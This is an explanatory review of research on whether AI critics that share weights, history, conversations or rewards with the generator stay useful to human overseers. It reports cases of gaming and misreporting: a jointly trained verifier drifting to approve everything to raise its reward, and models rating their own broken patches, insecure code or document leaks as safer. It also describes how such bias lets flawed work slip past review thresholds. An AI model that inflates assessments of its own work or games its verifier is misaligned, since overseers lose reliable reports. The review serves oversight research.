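# Does training a model to critique its own answers make its critiques less useful to human overseers?

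## What a critic is for and how it came to share a model with the answers it checks

In AI safety research, a critic is a language model that reads an answer and describes in words what is wrong with it. Researchers proposed critics to help people judge AI output that is too long or too technical to check unaided. Developers have since also used critiques to improve the answers themselves, because a model that can find fault with its own draft can often write a better one. Some developers therefore train a single model both to write answers and to criticise them, and it is not obvious that the resulting critiques still help human overseers.

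Suppose someone gives a model a short story about a quiet king who takes the narrator adventuring, and asks for a summary of the setting. The model replies that the story takes place in a medieval kingdom. But the story closes by thanking "Minecraft Steve", so the kingdom is inside a video game. The model that wrote the summary is the generator, also called the policy during training. A critic reads the story and the summary and points out that the summary should mention the video game. A reviser uses the critique to rewrite the summary, placing the kingdom in Minecraft. A human judge, who may only have skimmed the story, has to decide whether the original summary is sound. This example comes from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), an OpenAI study that much of the later work builds on.

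In the example, the reviser needs a critique that leads to a better summary, while the judge needs a true statement about the existing summary that is specific enough to check against the story. A critic's oversight value is how many more flaws the judge finds with the critic than without it, at an acceptable rate of false alarms. A critic can greatly improve answers and still have little oversight value.

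Generator, critic and reviser are roles, and one model can play all three. A shared critic has the same weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) as the generator. A separate critic has its own weights, though it may have started from the same base model. Developers train both kinds mainly by supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce output like the examples it is shown, so a critic trained only this way imitates critiques that somebody wrote. In reinforcement learning, a reward scores the model's own outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This pushes the critic towards whatever earns the reward, which may not be a critique a person can use.

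### The 2022 study

Training from human feedback assumes that people can tell good output from bad, as OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) explains. OpenAI was concerned that this assumption weakens on tasks such as finding every flaw in a large codebase, where a model might learn to produce work that looks right to its evaluators but isn't.

Saunders and colleagues tested a remedy on a deliberately modest task, summarising what a passage says about a given topic. They collected over 6,000 such questions and summaries on more than 2,000 passages. They also built companion tasks, which were to say whether a summary contains any flaw, write a critique of it, judge whether a given critique is valid and helpful, and rewrite the summary with or without a critique. They gathered the data in rounds. Once a model had learned the base task, people criticised and corrected its summaries.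 A new model learned from those corrections as well, and people then rated its critiques. In each round the researchers fine-tuned one model on everything collected so far, which by the end included about 15,000 critiques of topic summaries.

They put all of this into one model because joint training, they wrote, leaves "no capability asymmetry" between the two roles, so if the generator "knows about" a mistake, the critic should know about it too. This is meant to guard against a generator that exploits some subtle fact to write a misleading answer, which a critic without that fact would miss.

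The argument concerns what the critic knows, though, and doesn't guarantee that the critic will report it. Saunders and colleagues did find that their models were better at detecting flawed answers than at explaining the flaws. A critic that knows exactly what the generator knows also has the same gaps in its knowledge. OpenAI listed a related limitation of its whole approach: AI assistance in evaluation could amplify even subtle biases in the assistant.

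Paid labelers served as judges in the experiment that tested the critiques' value for oversight. Each question had three summaries. The study's best model wrote one, and a person wrote the other two, one honestly and one with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Each summary went to one judge who worked unaided and another who saw up to eight critiques from the same model. Both were told to list every flaw they could find, reading only as much of the passage as they needed. Judges who saw critiques could adopt one with a click and edit it.

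With the critiques on screen, judges found about 50% more flaws. The more detailed results come from two of the three kinds of summary:

| Measure | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which the judge found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Misleading summaries in which the judge found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
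| Share of judges' critiques that were valid, misleading summaries | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The row on validity matters most, because a judge who sees eight critiques might accept bad ones, which would make the higher count of flaws meaningless. So Saunders and colleagues had the people who wrote the misleading summaries check every critique the judges submitted. The critic's help added about a third of a valid critique per summary, while false alarms rose only from 27% to 29% of the judges' critiques. Apart from the time needed to write up more flaws, help did not noticeably slow the judges down.

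Most of the additional flaws that judges found were minor, and most were omissions, although judges also found more major and critical ones. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted, which could mean that the critiques were good or that judges were not inclined to rework them.

However, the experiment leaves much unknown about the effects of sharing a model. People wrote the planted flaws, so the rise from 27% to 45% does not measure how well a model catches its own mistakes. The model-written summaries are relevant to that, because the same model wrote the summaries and the critiques, but they had no intended flaws to check against. Every judge who had help got it from a shared critic, so the experiment only compares a shared critic with no critic and cannot show whether a separate critic would have done better.

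### Whether models can criticise themselves

Saunders and colleagues argue that a model may be able to find flaws in its own answers that it failed to avoid, because recognising an error is usually easier than avoiding it, much as checking a solution is easier than finding one. The plan depended on this being true. According to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), critiques can help people evaluate model-written summaries only if models can criticise their own output.

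Saunders and colleagues compared five models of increasing capability, each criticising its own summaries. Judges found flaws in the stronger models' summaries about 20% less often than in the weakest models' summaries, and the remaining flaws were harder to identify. Even so, judges rated the stronger models' self-critiques as helpful more often, both over all summaries and over only those in which people had found a flaw. This suggests that the models' ability to critique improved faster than their answers became harder to criticise.

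There are reasons for caution. The training data contained more critiques of answers from strong models than from weak ones, though the authors think this mattered little. On four artificial tasks where a program could check the critiques, such as adding six-digit numbers or alphabetising a list of words, the trend was similar but less clear. The best model's critiques were still substantially less helpful than human ones.

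The authors' caveat about their training method has since become the central issue. They had used only supervised fine-tuning, and they said they did not know whether the trend would disappear if reinforcement learning were used to train both answering and critiquing. They saw no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental.

### The reviser becomes the reader

The 2022 study also found that its larger models could improve their summaries by reading their own critiques. This worked better than simply asking for a better summary only when the researchers sampled several critiques and let the model pick the most promising one. Within months, researchers had developed a dedicated method for using a model's critiques to improve its own answers.

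*Constitutional AI* (2022), from the AI developer Anthropic, describes a procedure in which no human needs to read the critique. The researchers prompted a model with a request designed to draw out a harmful answer. They then told the model to criticise its answer against a written principle and rewrite it, and repeated the cycle with other principles. Afterwards they fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, using the critiques only to produce those rewrites.

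The researchers read samples from their 52-billion-parameter model and found that its critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but its revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. For large models, dropping the critique made no noticeable difference to harmlessness scores. The researchers kept it partly because it might make the model's reasoning more transparent. This is early and fairly direct evidence that a model can revise an answer well even when its critique would mislead a judge.

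Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) then showed in *Self-Refine* that the loop needs no extra training. They had a single model write an answer, comment on it and rewrite it, and reported an average improvement of about 20 percentage points over one-step answers across seven tasks. *DeepCritic* (2025) presents critics both as a route to scalable oversight, meaning human supervision that keeps up with more capable models, and as a way to help the generator refine its outputs.

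Reinforcement learning has also been used to train one model in both roles. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek first trained a verifier, a model that lists the problems in a mathematical proof and scores it. They then started a proof generator from the verifier's weights and trained it to write a proof and then analyze it, with the verifier grading both. The proof counted for 76% of the reward and the self-analysis for 24%. Their final model both writes and checks proofs, and with a great deal of computation it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. OpenAI's code generator and code reviewer are also "the same underlying model", according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025).

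### Four things to share

The phrase "a model that critiques itself" covers several different arrangements. A generator and a critic can share their training history, their weights, the conversation in which they work, and the reward that trains them. They often share all four, but they can share some without the others, and a fix for a problem caused by sharing one may not help with a problem caused by sharing another.

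Training history is everything the model learned before the roles of answerer and critic were separated, mainly from its pretraining text. If that text was wrong about something or left it out, every model trained from it starts with the same error or gap. A developer can copy the base model and train one copy to answer and the other to criticise, but the separate critic still inherits these problems. Only information from another source helps, such as a critic with a different training history or a test that the code has to pass.

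When a critic and a generator share weights, an update that serves one role also changes the other. A recent example is *AudioRSI* (2026), a method for training models that reason about sound. Its critic is a copy of the generator's weights, which compares lines of reasoning in pairs and rewards the better ones. The paper describes two advantages of this design, which are that it needs no outside judge and that it keeps the critic's standard close to the generator's own ability. Whether the second is an advantage depends on who will rely on the critic.

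When a model writes and critiques an answer in the same conversation, the critic sees the answer as something it has just written. *Constitutional AI* works this way, and *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) has one model alternate between a step of reasoning and a critique of that step. Before training against the problem, Shao and colleagues found that when their generator was asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to rate the proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. The verifier had also had training that the generator's self-assessment lacked, so it is hard to say how much of the leniency came from sharing a conversation. This kind of sharing is easy to undo by giving the same model the answer in a new conversation. The 2022 critic worked roughly like that. Its input was a passage, a question and an answer, and the answer could be a person's.

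With a shared reward, the critic's score depends on how the generator's answers turn out. The usual form is a revision reward, which the critic earns when the revised answer is better or correct. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes a careful version in which the critic is rewarded only if it identifies a real weakness, the generator follows the advice, and the targeted aspect improves. Training alternates between the generator and the critic, so each one's results depend on the other, although they are not simply one model under two prompts. To undo this kind of sharing, a developer has to reward the critic for something else, such as finding a flaw that a person confirms.

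An experiment at the AI company Cohere tested what happens when the critic and the answerer share both weights and reward, with no precautions. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to follow instructions such as length limits and forbidden words. The model answered, then gave a yes or no on each requirement in a checklist, and was rewarded for its own yeses. It gave no explanations, so the experiment concerns the critic's judgement, not its prose. Over 400 training steps, the model drifted towards approving everything. Its reward rose, while its score on IFEval, an instruction-following test that a program marks by fixed rules, fell from 73.9% to 55.1%.

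Dash and colleagues trace this to two mechanisms. The first, which they call correlated priors, is that the verifier is likely to be overconfident about the answers the generator produces most easily. The second, gradient coupling, is that updates to the shared weights can raise the reward by improving the answers or by making the verifier laxer, and nothing in training favours better answers. With examples of known correctness, repeated votes and a penalty for approving failed answers, the same set-up reached 77.0%. The 2022 caveat was therefore well founded, at least for yes-or-no verdicts, but the damage was avoidable.

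Correlated priors come with a shared history, and they would survive a split into two models. Gradient coupling would not. A further run from Dash and colleagues gives some idea of the difference, because in it they used a frozen copy of the starting model as the verifier. That copy had the generator's whole history, but no update could loosen its standards. The generator ended at 73.8%, almost exactly where it began, whereas an outside verifier with stronger instruction-following took it to 82.4%. The frozen copy taught the generator nothing, but it did not drag it down either. The live shared verifier did. (The collapsed run lasted 400 steps and these two lasted 200, so the sizes of the gaps are only rough.)

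The same distinction applies to a critic whose critiques a human judge reads. A separate critic built on the generator's base model already has the blind spots that come from that base, so the harm from joint training is only any harm it adds to them. Measuring that harm requires two critics with the same base model and the same critique training, only one of which is also trained to write the answers. A critic built on an unrelated model would be the wrong comparison, because part of its advantage would come from different training data.

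## Errors that the generator and the critic share

Developers often test a critic on flaws that its own generator did not produce, such as mistakes that people planted or wrong answers from other models. The critic's recall is the share of those flaws that it reports. In use, however, the critic reviews its own generator's answers, and it will probably miss any flaw caused by a gap in knowledge that the two share. Its recall on the test can therefore be higher than its recall in use.

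What this costs a human overseer depends on how many flaws get past both the critic and the judge:

flaws that pass = flaws present × chance that the critic misses a flaw × chance that the judge misses a flaw the critic missed

In an invented example, a generator writes 100 flawed answers with one flaw each. The judge acts on every flaw the critic points out and catches 30% of the others unaided. On a test set of other people's answers, the shared critic reports 80% of the flaws and a separate, weaker critic reports 70%. On this generator's answers, the shared critic drops to 60%, while the separate critic, which has fewer of the generator's blind spots, drops only to 65%.

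| Critic | Recall on this generator's flaws | Flaws the critic misses | Flaws that also get past the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 60% | 40 | 28 |
| Separate, weaker | 65% | 35 | 24.5 |
| Shared, after further training | 70% | 30 | 21 |

A developer who relied on the test set would have picked the shared critic, even though it lets more flaws through. But if training raised the shared critic's recall on its own flaws to 70%, only 21 flaws would pass and it would become the better choice.

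The example assumes that the judge believes every correct critique and that false alarms do no harm. It also assumes that the judge catches 30% of the remaining flaws whichever critic went first, which is doubtful because a better critic may miss only the flaws that people also find hardest to catch. If the judge caught only 18% of what the improved critic missed, the improved critic would have no advantage over the separate one. The example also keeps the number of flawed answers at 100. If training one model in both roles improved its answers, so that only 87 or 88 were flawed, the shared critic with 60% recall would match the separate one.

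### How often models miss their own mistakes

Most experiments on shared errors use verifiers, which accept or reject an answer without having to explain why. Their results are still relevant to critiques, because a model that detects no flaw in an answer has none to describe. But models can also detect flaws that they fail to explain, so recall measured on verdicts is more likely to overstate than understate how many flaws a critic would explain.

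In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six fairly small open-weight models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, in a new conversation and without being told which model had written them. Some models accept almost any answer, and some make more believable mistakes than others, so the researchers adjusted for both. Every model was still more likely to accept a wrong answer it had produced itself, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high as for other models' wrong answers.

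The effect on recall is large. A verifier that rejects 40% of other models' wrong answers would reject about 22% of its own at the low end of this range and about 7% at the high end.

Favouritism towards its own work can't easily explain this, because the model did not know whose answer it was reading. Another result from Jin and colleagues suggests a simpler cause, which is that the model tends to repeat its mistakes. When they hid the wrong answer and had the model answer the question again, it made the same mistake or a compatible one in 79% of cases.

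On medical images, the models accepted an average of 71% of their own wrong answers. In a comparison of five models, acceptance of wrong answers was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general benchmarks than on medical images.

*Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, calculates how little a checker's approval should raise confidence in an answer when the generator and the checker share errors. It defines error coupling as the probability that the checker accepts an answer, given that the answer is wrong. If a checker accepts 71% of wrong answers, its approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by at most 1/0.71, or about 1.4. A judge who starts out 50% confident in an answer should therefore be no more than about 58% confident after the checker approves it.

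Asking the same model for another critique doesn't help much if it approved the answer because of a blind spot. The preprint proves a version of this, assuming that once the answer and the blind spot are known, the checker's output gives no further information about whether the answer is correct. Under that assumption, a judge would learn no more from any number of further critiques than from knowing the blind spot itself. Several critiques from one model, such as the judges in the 2022 study had, can cover more of the flaws the model can detect, but if none of them mentions a flaw, the model may be unable to detect it.

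### Measuring how far errors overlap

To choose a critic whose errors differ from the generator's, a developer has to measure the overlap, and raw agreement is a poor guide. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance alone. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that corrects for this, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

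CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

They defined it for multiple-choice questions. A model gives each option a probability. For each question, one multiplies the two models' probabilities for every option and adds up the products, and the average of these sums over all questions is the observed agreement. It is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach:

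chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1/(k − 1)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and k is the number of options in a question. The product a₁a₂ covers agreement on the right answer, and the rest of the expression covers choosing the same wrong answer by chance. CAPA runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the models agree as often as unrelated models would.

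Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right and are always fully confident. Their chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. If they give the same answer 85% of the time, CAPA is (0.85 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.57.

CAPA counts two models as disagreeing when they give different wrong answers, whereas an older measure, error consistency, counts them as agreeing whenever both are wrong. CAPA's approach is more useful for oversight because a critic that would have made a different mistake may still object to the generator's.

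Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether models that act as judges favor models like themselves. Nine judge models marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. The more similar a model was to the judge, the more of its answers the judge passed, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, since a model that resembles a capable judge is often capable too. With accuracy held constant, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for all nine judges. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, passed 71% of the answers from its much smaller sibling Qwen2.5-7B and only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%.

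The same researchers then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA rose with accuracy, so the more capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions did not seem to explain this, because similarity rose only slightly with difficulty. The evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice tests. To establish cause, researchers would need a way to make a model less similar to others without making it worse, which Goel and colleagues call an open problem.

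Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choice. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, they matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice.

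They also estimated what makes two models agree on errors. On HELM, coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same company added 7 points and the same architecture another 8, while the same increase in accuracy added 5. Both data sets support the conclusion that errors converge with capability, but a shared origin mattered more than accuracy only on the Hugging Face leaderboard.

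Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading others. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the one that supplied the key, because a wrong answer was marked right whenever the key contained the same mistake. A critic that is stronger than the generator will therefore catch many errors that it would not make itself, but it will still miss the errors they share.

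### Consistency between the two roles

One reason to want the generator and the critic to apply the same standard is that a reviewer that enforces rules the writer never had in mind produces confusing reviews. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measured how often a model agrees with itself across the two roles. Each of ten models produced something with a stated property and then judged whether its own output had that property. In one test, the model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then answer the rewritten question. The tests drew on 491 concepts, and the models varied widely in consistency.

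The researchers compared these scores with a set of clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more self-consistent models reproduced more of the mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' scores on medical exam questions. A rise of 0.1 in self-consistency, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect consistency), was associated with about 12% higher odds of reproducing a mistake.

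This is weak evidence that a critic can agree with the generator because both are wrong in the same way. The pattern held only between models; a single model did not make more mistakes on the concepts it applied most consistently. The comparison also covered only ten models, and a model that tends to answer yes to everything will look consistent on many of the tests.

The result also depended heavily on one test, in which a model writes a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. Mancoridis and Hitzig connect this to a common clinical failure, where the advice is broadly right but leaves out a safety warning or the signs that call for urgent care. A model that omits something when writing an answer may also fail to notice the omission when reviewing it.

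### Critics from another developer

The broadest comparison suggests that a critic from another company does help, though it may not add much if capable models make similar mistakes whoever builds them. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine tasks that ranged from Sudoku to general knowledge. Each model checked its own answers, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families.

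The study's measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. If 60% of a model's answers are right and 75% of those the verifier accepts are right, the gain is 15 points. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from another model family. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to those of the model they were checking. This held even between families, so similarity matters beyond whether two models share a developer.

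Some of the advantage may arise because Lu and colleagues averaged each verifier's results over many other models, including weak ones whose mistakes are easier to spot. *Mind the Gap* (2024) had already reported that the benefit of checking grows with the verifier's ability and shrinks as the generator gets stronger.

Two studies of written critiques have the same problem, because they tested models' critiques of their own work and of other work on different solutions. In *RealCritic* (2025), most models' critiques of their own work led to corrections of under 5% of wrong solutions, while critiques of other solutions led to corrections of 30–45% on basic tasks. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower when it criticised its own output than when it criticised other models'. These gaps may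 simply reflect that a strong model's remaining errors are harder for any critic to find. Jin and colleagues' experiment is more convincing on this point because all six models judged the same wrong answers.

Studies of judge panels give a rough idea of how much independence a second model family adds. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops, found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By that formula, a second judge from the same family adds about 0.3 of an independent vote, and one from another family adds about 0.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found similarly little independence in a larger panel, where nine judges from seven families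 carried the information of about 2.2 independent ones.

Choosing a critic from a different model family sometimes makes no difference. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that a Gemma model's errors resembled a large Qwen model's more than the errors of two Qwen models of different sizes resembled each other. Using a Gemma model as the auditor did not reduce the errors. The largest gain, 10 points, came from the arrangement with the least overlap in errors, and the smallest, 3 points, from the one with the most. The helpful difference was between a model that was reluctant to commit to an answer and one that decided readily. The experiment compared only six arrangements, so these results are suggestive at most.

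A generator and a critic from different companies can still share errors. Kim and colleagues found that two models, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, though there is no publicly stated connection between them. A developer who wants a critic that makes different errors from the generator should measure how often their errors overlap on the task at hand, not rely on which company made each model.

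*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured the gain from using a different model on a task closer to human oversight, reviewing software and documents. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each of which was given five planted errors. The same model in a new session and models by OpenAI and Google then reviewed them. A single review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than one by Claude on F1, a score that combines recall and precision. But one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two Claude reviews.

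Reviewer quality explains at least part of this. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not significant. A cheaper model from another developer, Google, reviewed Claude's work no better than Claude did. The study is a single-author preprint, its automatic scoring method was not audited, and the raw output of the same-model reviews no longer exists.

Claude inserted the planted errors on instruction, in separate sessions, so it evidently could recognise them as errors. They can't represent the mistakes a model makes because it doesn't know better, which a shared critic should miss most often. Song's comparison may therefore understate the benefit of a second model on naturally occurring flaws.

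### When checking is easier than answering

The main reply to these concerns, which Saunders and colleagues relied on, is that critiquing an answer is easier than producing one. This is plainly true for some tasks. Filling in a Sudoku grid can take a long search, but anyone can check a finished grid by going through its rows, columns and boxes. Lu and colleagues found the largest verifier gains on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics.

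Gains were smaller on questions of general or specialised knowledge. To check whether a capital city is right, a model needs much the same fact that it needed to name the city. The evidence on facts is not settled, however. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares the gap between checking and answering to the difference between recognising and recalling something in human memory. In an earlier test, one Qwen model was no better at checking factual answers than at giving them, but the paper disputes that this rules out an advantage for checking on facts in general.

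Jin and colleagues found that checking an answer isn't automatically easier than producing one. Their models had to find the same detail in the image whether they were answering or checking, so the check became a second attempt at the same problem. The researchers then had the same model follow a different procedure: name the smallest visible difference between the proposed answer and a rival answer, look for that difference without seeing either answer, and only then decide which answer the observation supported. This cut the acceptance of wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that re-solved the question.

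*VeriHarness* (2026) gives a general account of why a model can usefully check itself. The verifier can focus on one claim at a time, compare attempts that disagree, look up a source or rerun a calculation, and follow checklists built from past failures. It can do all of this with the same weights as the generator. Several of these methods bring in information that the generator did not use, which is needed to catch errors that the generator and critic share. They also help a human judge, who can check the cited source or the rerun calculation instead of taking the critic's word. But the methods depend on the task having something concrete to check, which is often missing when judging whether a summary leaves out the main point.

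### Shared pretraining or joint training

None of these experiments separates the effect of joint training from that of shared pretraining. Most used finished models and compared how a model handled its own errors with how it handled errors from other sources. Any difference could come from the pretraining text, later training, or both.

Lu and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of training. They compared Qwen models before and after reinforcement learning that improved their reasoning. Afterward, the models accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from checking their own work, but they became better at checking answers from other model families. So training a model to answer can widen the gap between the share of other models' errors it catches and the share of its own, even without training it to critique.

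But the generator had also changed, so the errors that remained after training may have been harder to find, especially since the Qwen3 models already checked themselves while answering in 96% of their outputs. To tell whether the verifier got worse, researchers would have to give the old and new verifiers the same wrong answers. Lu and colleagues leave open whether the bias begins in pretraining or later.

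Two models with separate weights can still make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared two judges that were trained from the same base model and differed only in the random seed used for reinforcement learning. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Because the two judges shared a training procedure as well as a base model, this result does not show how much of the correlation comes from the base model alone.

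Dash and colleagues isolated the effect of continued updates to shared weights by comparing a live shared verifier with a frozen copy. However, they measured how good the generator became, not how many of its flaws a critic could still find. Their further tests suggest that joint training need not make the problem worse. The shared verifier worked better when its training included fresh samples from the current generator alongside examples with known answers. They attribute this to the fresh samples, which expose the verifier to the generator's current mistakes. Such exposure might raise a shared critic's recall from 60% to 70% in the invented example, provided that the correct labels don't come from the model's own judgement.

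None of these studies compares two critics that differ only in whether they were also trained to answer. Such an experiment would give both critics the same flawed answers, some from the jointly trained model and some from an unrelated one. If joint training itself is harmful, switching from the unrelated model's answers to the jointly trained model's should lower the jointly trained critic's recall of flaws more than the other critic's.

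## How models judge work that appears as their own

A model can also overlook a flaw that it is able to detect. It may rate code as fairly safe right after writing it, but rate the same code as dangerous in a new conversation. The model has the same knowledge both times, so gaps in its knowledge can't explain the different ratings. The two cases differ in whether the conversation presents the code as the model's own work, which a developer can change without retraining the model.

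In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) define the bias as a model's tendency to rate an action as more correct or less risky when the conversation implies that the model took it.

### One action in three places

Khullar and colleagues tested 10 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on actions ranging from code patches to forwarded emails. They compared ratings of the same action in three settings. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the later-turn version, it appeared as the model's previous reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn version, the model wrote the action and rated it in a single reply.

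The code-correctness experiment shows the harm from the bias most clearly, because the software projects' own tests could establish which patches worked. The measure was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means guessing.

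| Where the model's own patch appeared | AUROC | Pairs ranked the wrong way round |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 | about 1 in 100 |
| Later turn | 0.92 | about 8 in 100 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | about 11 in 100 |

The bias raised the ratings of broken patches more than those of working ones, so some broken patches received scores typical of working patches, and no threshold can separate them. If the bias had raised every rating by the same amount, AUROC would not have changed, and a developer could have compensated by requiring a higher score.

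Models sometimes rated an unsafe action as much safer when it appeared as their own. Khullar and colleagues planted instructions to write insecure code in the comments of code repositories, and kept the cases where the model obeyed. In one setting, this bias made a model five times as likely to approve such a patch. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were 5 to 10 times rarer. In an earlier version of the work, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, models that were forced to click a phishing link then rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

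Khullar and colleagues found that giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason about harmful code did not consistently reduce the bias. This result comes from one model in one setting, though the bias also appeared in other reasoning models.

Telling a model that it wrote the code had little effect. In new conversations, Khullar and colleagues told each model that it had written a patch, that another model had written it, or nothing about who wrote it. Each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point across these conditions on the ten-point scale. Removing the author's name from an answer is therefore a weak remedy if the answer still appears in the model's own turn.

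### Why tests on fixed examples miss the bias

In an on-policy evaluation, a model rates work it has just produced. In an off-policy evaluation, it rates fixed examples from another source, which the experimenter may insert into the conversation as if the model had written them. Off-policy evaluations are convenient because a developer can label the examples once and reuse them on every new model.

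Khullar and colleagues had models rate one another's patches in the later-turn and same-turn formats. The inflation occurred mainly when the rater had written the patch itself, and it often disappeared when another model had written it. In their off-policy test of code correctness, AUROC was 0.99 in both formats. A developer who ran only this test would conclude that asking a follow-up question in the same conversation was harmless.

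Suppose the developer sends every patch rated below 6 to a human reviewer. On the fixed examples, the ratings of broken patches are spread evenly between 2 and 5, so the reviewer sees all of them. In use, the model rates its own broken patches two points higher, between 4 and 7. About a third of them score 6 or higher and skip the review, which the developer could not have predicted from the test results.

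The paper is inconsistent about which model produced the AUROC figures. The text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor, but a caption describes GPT-5 rating its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's. If the caption is right, part of the gap between the on-policy and off-policy results may come from using different monitors. That difference would not explain the on-policy drop from 0.99 to 0.89.

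Off-policy results also varied by task. On computer-use scenarios that the models had not created, ratings still shifted noticeably in the models' favor. On fixed essays about ethical questions, seven of ten models were on average harsher when the essay appeared as their own. Khullar and colleagues tested only short, simple exchanges, not the long sessions in which coding agents now work, so the size of the bias in those sessions is unknown.

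### Errors that models correct only in other people's text

An experiment on arithmetic and reasoning errors separates the position of a mistake from everything else about it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same error either into a user's message or into the model's own unfinished reply. Told by a user that 1 + 1 = 3, a model replied that the answer was 2. When the same statement stood in its own reply, it simply stopped there. Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot:

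blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Tsui found an average blind spot of 64.5% across 14 open-weight models that do not reason at length before answering. A model has a blind spot of about that size if it reaches the right answer 60% of the time when the error is the user's but 21% of the time when the error is its own, a relative drop of 65%.

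In an online discussion of *Self-Attribution Bias*, a reader asked how much of the effect comes from the process that led up to the action. Tsui's result helps answer this, because the experiment had no such process, and changing only the label showing who was speaking was enough to produce the effect. In two small models, Tsui also found a direction in the internal activations that tracks this label. Shifting the activations towards the "user" end made the models correct more of the errors in their own turn.

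But the experiment measured whether these models corrected themselves without being asked as they continued their replies. A critic is explicitly asked to look for flaws, which may remove part of the blind spot. Just adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

The inserted errors were also ones the models could often recognize. But when Tsui moved the models' own mistakes into a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of these mistakes that the models had the knowledge to catch, since a model may miss an error it could have recognized.

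### Self-preference and what remains of it

Earlier studies instead tested whether a model prefers its own text to someone else's. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) call this self-preference when human readers consider the texts equally good. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles, and all three favored their own. GPT-4 could also tell its own summaries from those of people and the other two models with 73.5% accuracy.

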